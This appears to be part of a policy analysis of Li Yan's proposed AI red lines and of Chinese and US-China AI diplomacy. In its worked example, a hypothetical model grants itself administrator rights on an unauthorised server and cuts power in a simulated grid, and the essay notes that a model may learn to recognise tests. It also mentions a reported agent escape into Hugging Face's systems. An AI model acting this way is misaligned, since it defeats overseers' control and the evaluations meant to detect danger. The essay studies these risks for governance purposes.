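A red line marks a risk that nobody should tolerate. A model crosses it when there is a "credible" path to mass casualties, the collapse of society, the paralysis of critical infrastructure or a threat to human existence, even if no harm has happened yet. The developer must immediately suspend both research and deployment. A third party then checks the finding, the strictest controls apply, and the authorities try to stop the danger from spreading.

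A yellow line marks a risk that calls for high alert. The triggers are unusual capabilities, behaviour that oversteps the model's limits, and other signs of danger. The developer can continue but must carry out a full assessment, monitor the model more closely, strengthen its safeguards and restrict its uses.

Li says the thresholds should build on documents such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, which three Chinese companies have signed. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024. But as Concordia AI points out, the Seoul document puts more weight on defining critical thresholds, which probably made it more useful to Li. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and Li's main change is to make the thresholds mandatory and add outside checks.

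To put the red lines into practice, Li proposes international bans on five uses or behaviours:

- lethal attacks by autonomous weapons without human supervision, with the final decision always left to a person;
- large-scale destructive cyberattacks that AI carries out autonomously;
- the use of AI to design, make or spread dangerous biological agents or technology for weapons of mass destruction;
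- the use of AI for large-scale political deception, forged identities, the manipulation of public opinion and the creation of social division;
- AI that copies itself, improves itself or gains higher access rights across computer systems without human approval.

Lang's distinction between accidental and deliberate harm helps here. The fifth ban covers what a model does by itself, which a developer might prevent with technical controls. The third and fourth mostly cover what people do with a model, so enforcing them also requires police, courts and some agreement between governments on what counts as an offence.

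That agreement would be hardest to reach on the fourth ban. Political deception can do great damage, but not on the scale of mass casualties, and "social division" is vague enough to cover ordinary political argument, so a government could use the ban against its critics. The second ban is too narrow, because the word "autonomously" seems to leave out an attack that a person directs with extensive help from AI.

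The fifth ban would affect normal research, such as using one model to help train the next. Li doesn't say whether a single approval would cover a company's whole project or whether a person would have to approve each step.

The idea of red lines was already familiar in China. The appendix to the joint report lists a statement on them from a 2024 meeting in Beijing. Gao counted safety red lines among the symbolic declarations that governments issue to look like leaders, usually with no means of enforcement. Li does say what should happen after a model crosses a red line.

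### One model under the scheme

Suppose a company is testing a new model before release. It asks the model to repair software on one server, and the model gives itself administrator rights on a second server it was not authorised to use.

This looks like a yellow-line case, since the model has overstepped its limits. The company would have to assess the model fully and watch it more closely. But the fifth ban also covers a model that gains higher access rights across systems without approval, and Li presents the bans as a way to implement the red lines. On that reading, the company would have to stop work. One could reconcile the two readings by treating an incident inside a sealed test as yellow and the same incident outside it as red, but Li doesn't draw that distinction.

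If the company chooses yellow and tests further, the model might cut off the power in a simulated electricity network in three attempts out of twenty. The paralysis of critical infrastructure is a red-line outcome, so the model's classification depends on whether three in twenty is a credible path to it. The company could argue that a real network has staff defending it, and an outside tester could answer that a real attacker can try more than twenty times. Li wants thresholds to rest on scientific assessment, but gives no standard test and no rule for doubtful results.

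At this point only the company has the results. Li's scheme brings in the third party after the line has been crossed, so the company has to report a finding that will stop its own work. Li also proposes safety tests before release, and records and audits throughout a model's life. These would make a bad result harder to hide, but someone outside the company would still have to read the records in time.

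Li doesn't say who the third party would be. The safety institutes are an obvious candidate because they already test advanced models. But each one belongs to a government or, in a few cases, a group of governments, and a rival state might not trust its findings or let its staff inspect a domestic company. In the conclusion of the 2026 paper, Li assigns independent assessment to research institutions and oversight to international organisations, but doesn't connect either role to the red lines.

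The order to halt is even harder, because the company's home government has the legal power to give it but may fear handing the lead to a competitor abroad. Li doesn't say whether other developers with similar models would also have to stop. If they don't, the country that tests most honestly is put at the greatest disadvantage. Making them stop would require finding out which models are similar, which means inspecting companies in several countries at once.

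Li also does not explain how a halt would end. If the company retrains the model and it then fails all twenty attempts on the simulated network, the danger may be gone, or the model may have become better at recognising a test. The scheme has no rule for deciding whether the company may resume work.

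## Where CICIR and its critics disagree

In 2026 two organisations outside China published nearly opposite readings of Chinese AI diplomacy. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, thinks China is mostly serving its own interests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, thinks China may really want an agreement about those dangers. Both discuss Chinese government policy and neither mentions CICIR, so their arguments apply to Li Yan only where Li and the government want the same thing.

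### Two readings of Chinese policy

CICIR and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) both draw on Xi Jinping's speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, Xi called for openness and sharing, keeping AI under human control, inclusiveness, and an important UN role in writing the rules. The Strategist accepts that "Xi said all the right words" but objects to the motive, calling China's effort "largely self-serving", a way to catch up on the technology and export illiberal values. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says China wants foreign models, talent, chips and research because it needs them at this stage.

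The Strategist is especially scornful of Xi's opposition to "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". It takes this as an attack on American technology restrictions and considers it hypocritical, since Beijing has itself treated trade, data, finance and rare earths as security matters. This criticism does apply to CICIR's writing, because Li made the same complaint a month before Xi, and Chinese limits on rare earths would be as good an example of overstretching as American limits on chips.

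But a self-serving proposal can still be sincere, or useful to others. A government that both feared losing control of AI and wanted better chips could have given the same speech. The Strategist's own advice, that liberal powers strengthen AI governance before China can write the rules, would also serve those powers' interests.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo of quotations, makes the case for taking China at its word. In the Shanghai speech, Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning a huge and obvious threat that people ignore. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press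 the stop button at critical moments". MIRI also cites an agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

MIRI chose these quotations to show that China wants to coordinate, so readers can't tell from them how often Chinese officials say something else. Alongside officials, the memo also quotes academics such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has warned of human extinction but doesn't speak for the government. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) are more cautious in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They found real concern about safety among Chinese leaders, but a more immediate interest in economic growth.

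The official statements are still some evidence that China would talk, because senior officials have repeated the warning in front of foreign governments for three years, which makes refusing more embarrassing. They are much weaker evidence that China would accept a limit on its own companies.

### Wider participation or Chinese influence

Li wants the UN to lead because every country has a seat there. The Strategist suggests that China's appeals to developing countries may be a way of spreading Chinese rules. The World AI Cooperation Organization is a good test of the two views because China proposed and hosts it.

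The organisation is not part of the UN. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing on 16 July. The next day he called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This overstates the continuity, since in 2023 China had supported talks on an institution "within the United Nations framework". Guterres also said that every nation needs a seat at the table, but the organisation had 29 founding members and did not yet offer that.

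The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. China is probably the twenty-ninth. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. On 9 November China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said there were 38 founding members. It also said that China was the first to ratify the agreement, which the standing committee of its legislature did on 6 November.

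On this evidence, the United States, Canada, Britain and the EU countries did not join, so the organisation lacks most of the governments whose companies build the most capable models. The absence of other countries is harder to interpret. The conference that week drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many evidently attended without signing, but governments often need months to approve a treaty, and some signed later.

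The membership partly supports Li's side. Most of these countries do not belong to the network of AI safety institutes, and Brazil and Indonesia are too large and independent to count as Chinese clients. The head of a Singapore digital economy institute told Xinhua that Southeast Asian countries need an open arrangement in which they can use AI, benefit from it and help write the rules. Xinhua is Chinese state media and was unlikely to print a hostile answer, but many small countries would probably say the same.

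The Strategist can cite the organisation's plans as evidence. The Foreign Ministry says the organisation will concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. Xi has also promised AI application centres with six groups of countries, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. If Chinese companies supply the equipment and Chinese officials teach the courses, the people who later regulate AI in those countries will have trained on Chinese systems and learned Chinese standards. American and European training would have a similar effect.

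The Strategist also gives a reason to doubt that China will succeed. China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in outer space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but few countries supported it. The AI organisation already has more support, with 38 members. However, joining a body that offers training requires very little of a government, so membership is weak evidence that a country accepts Chinese views on how to govern AI.

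Xinhua's summaries of the agreement list the organisation's aims as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but mention no power to make binding rules or inspect companies. In November the Foreign Ministry was still talking about getting the organisation running. A body without those powers can't force Chinese standards on its members or stop a dangerous model in any country.

The organisation's voting rules and budget would settle part of this dispute, by showing whether China has a veto, whether the other members can outvote it on a technical standard, and who pays. The rest depends on how China treats a member that takes the training but buys American models and opposes China in the UN's AI dialogue. The organisation is widening participation if that member keeps its place in the programme, but The Strategist is right if the help stops.

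### Whether Western safety policy excludes China

In a 2025 interview, Li accused the United States of working with a small group of allies and excluding others. The evidence for this is mixed, partly because Western governments have followed several policies at once. Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit, but other governments later built a network of safety institutes without China.

Until February 2025, the network's members had the excuse that China had no institute to send. That month, China launched its AI Safety and Development Association in Paris. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people about the association and concluded that its main job was to represent China in international discussions. They saw this as a sign that China was willing to discuss the most advanced AI outside the UN, even though it usually prefers to work through the UN.

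The association's loose structure is a poor reason to exclude it from the network, since Canada and France, which both belong, also built their institutes out of existing institutions. Its lack of a testing programme is a better reason, since joint testing is much of what the network does. But some of the association's members do test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Members' tests have covered whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals, although Singer and colleagues say the quality of such work is sometimes unclear.

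Foreign governments also can't be sure whom the association speaks for. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, and they found few signs that the association would restrain Chinese developers. A foreign institute could agree on a testing method with the association without knowing whether any Chinese company would have to use it.

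None of this establishes whether the network refused China or China never asked to join. A record of an application or an invitation would settle that. An easier test would be for the network to invite one of the Chinese laboratories to one joint exercise. If Beijing refused, Li's complaint would be considerably weaker.

The American chip controls clearly exclude China, since their purpose is to keep the best chips from it. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the limits again, including on computing power that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. American officials defend the controls on grounds of national security. The controls are a separate policy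 from the safety institutes' testing and research, so Britain's invitation to Bletchley does not answer a complaint about them.

China excludes American AI too. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua research centre CISS, described both sides' measures in *Foreign Policy* in August 2026. After a Chinese national database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude models, Alibaba banned its staff from using them. The United States restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots, and its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Xiao worried that such steps would undermine the upcoming talks between the two governments.

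### What happened in the US-China talks

The two governments had held one official meeting on AI before, in Geneva in May 2024. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that it produced no joint statement. In May 2026, President Donald Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to restart the talks (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* has the Chinese announcement).

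China and the United States held talks on AI in the United States in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry confirming the meeting but does not report what the two sides said about AI. Xi then urged at the White House on 24 September that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

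The results came out in a White House fact sheet the following night. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) It was unclear which incidents would count or what either side would have to disclose. In November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

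Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes him applying this to "any military decisions" and then, in the same sentence, to "major military actions". The second phrase is much narrower, since few commanders would call a drone attack on a single truck a major action. The reported terms include no way for either country to check that the other complies.

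Even so, the November meeting is evidence that the United States can exclude China from its best hardware while including it in talks about risk. Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new restrictions just before they talked. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but the two leaders still reached a very general agreement. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

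The talks are also awkward for Li's argument. Li objects to a few powerful countries making the rules, but the Chinese government is discussing the most serious risks with just one other country, and China is the only developing country taking part. This suggests that Beijing objects less to small groups when it is a member, though the talks may well be the quickest way to deal with the most capable models.

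The incident channel will be a better test of cooperation between the two governments than the communiqués. Xiao mentions a reported case in which an OpenAI agent escaped during testing and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open Chinese model, made by the company formerly known as Zhipu AI, helped to contain it. If something similar happens again and either government promptly warns the other about a model from its own country, the two countries will have a working safety arrangement outside the network of institutes.

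### What a CICIR article is evidence of

CICIR belongs to the Ministry of State Security, so readers may take Li's 2026 paper as a statement of government policy. They can check this by comparing Li's red lines, which would force developers to stop work on dangerous models, with what the government has said and done.

Xi's speech came a month after the date on Li's paper. In the passages MIRI quotes, Xi asks for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain "always under human control". Li asks for all of these in some form, but much of this predates both texts. The 2023 Initiative already required human control, and Zhang Jun asked the Security Council that July for systems of risk warning and response. Xi's speechwriters and Li were most likely drawing on the same official positions. The resemblance doesn't show that Li influenced the speech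 or saw a draft.

Zhang wanted people to be able to halt an AI system. Li's own contribution is a requirement that the developer stop, even at the research stage. Neither MIRI nor The Strategist quotes Xi proposing anything like this. That is only weak evidence against government support, because a head of state opening a conference would rarely discuss thresholds and inspections.

Chinese regulators have to be more specific. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim rules for generative AI services. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment. But the rules exempt research and development that does not offer a service to the public in mainland China, whereas Li's red line would cover that work too. In September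 2025 a national standards committee came closer to Li's concerns by covering loss of control in the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. But that framework is guidance, so a company can depart from it without breaking the law.

Li goes well beyond the 2023 rules, but those rules govern services inside China, while Li's proposal is for all countries. Officials may also be preparing stricter rules. Li could be arguing for a policy that a ministry already favours, or for one that it has rejected.

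CICIR's record as a guide to later policy is mixed. In 2024 an office head at CICIR and the joint report that CICIR sponsored both called for an international AI institution under the UN. China proposed a new organisation the following year, but set it up outside the UN.

Li's 2026 paper is worse on the same subject because it leaves out the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed almost a year earlier. Li may have had no part in the negotiations, or may have preferred not to discuss them before the signing. A foreign diplomat who relied on the paper would still have missed China's main project of that summer.

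It did better on the talks with the United States. The incident channel and the Shenzhen agreement both fit Li's list of starting issues, which included shared early warnings and human oversight of autonomous weapons. Li may not have needed inside knowledge to choose these, since Xi and Biden had already agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024.

The paper does show that a senior researcher at a state security body can publicly propose an enforced halt to dangerous AI research, with no exception for Chinese companies. The subject is evidently open for discussion in China. Evidence that the government agrees would have to come from Chinese diplomats proposing a mandatory halt in talks with the United States or at the UN, or from a Chinese regulator imposing one at home. A domestic rule would be much stronger evidence, because Chinese companies would have to obey it even if no other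 country followed.
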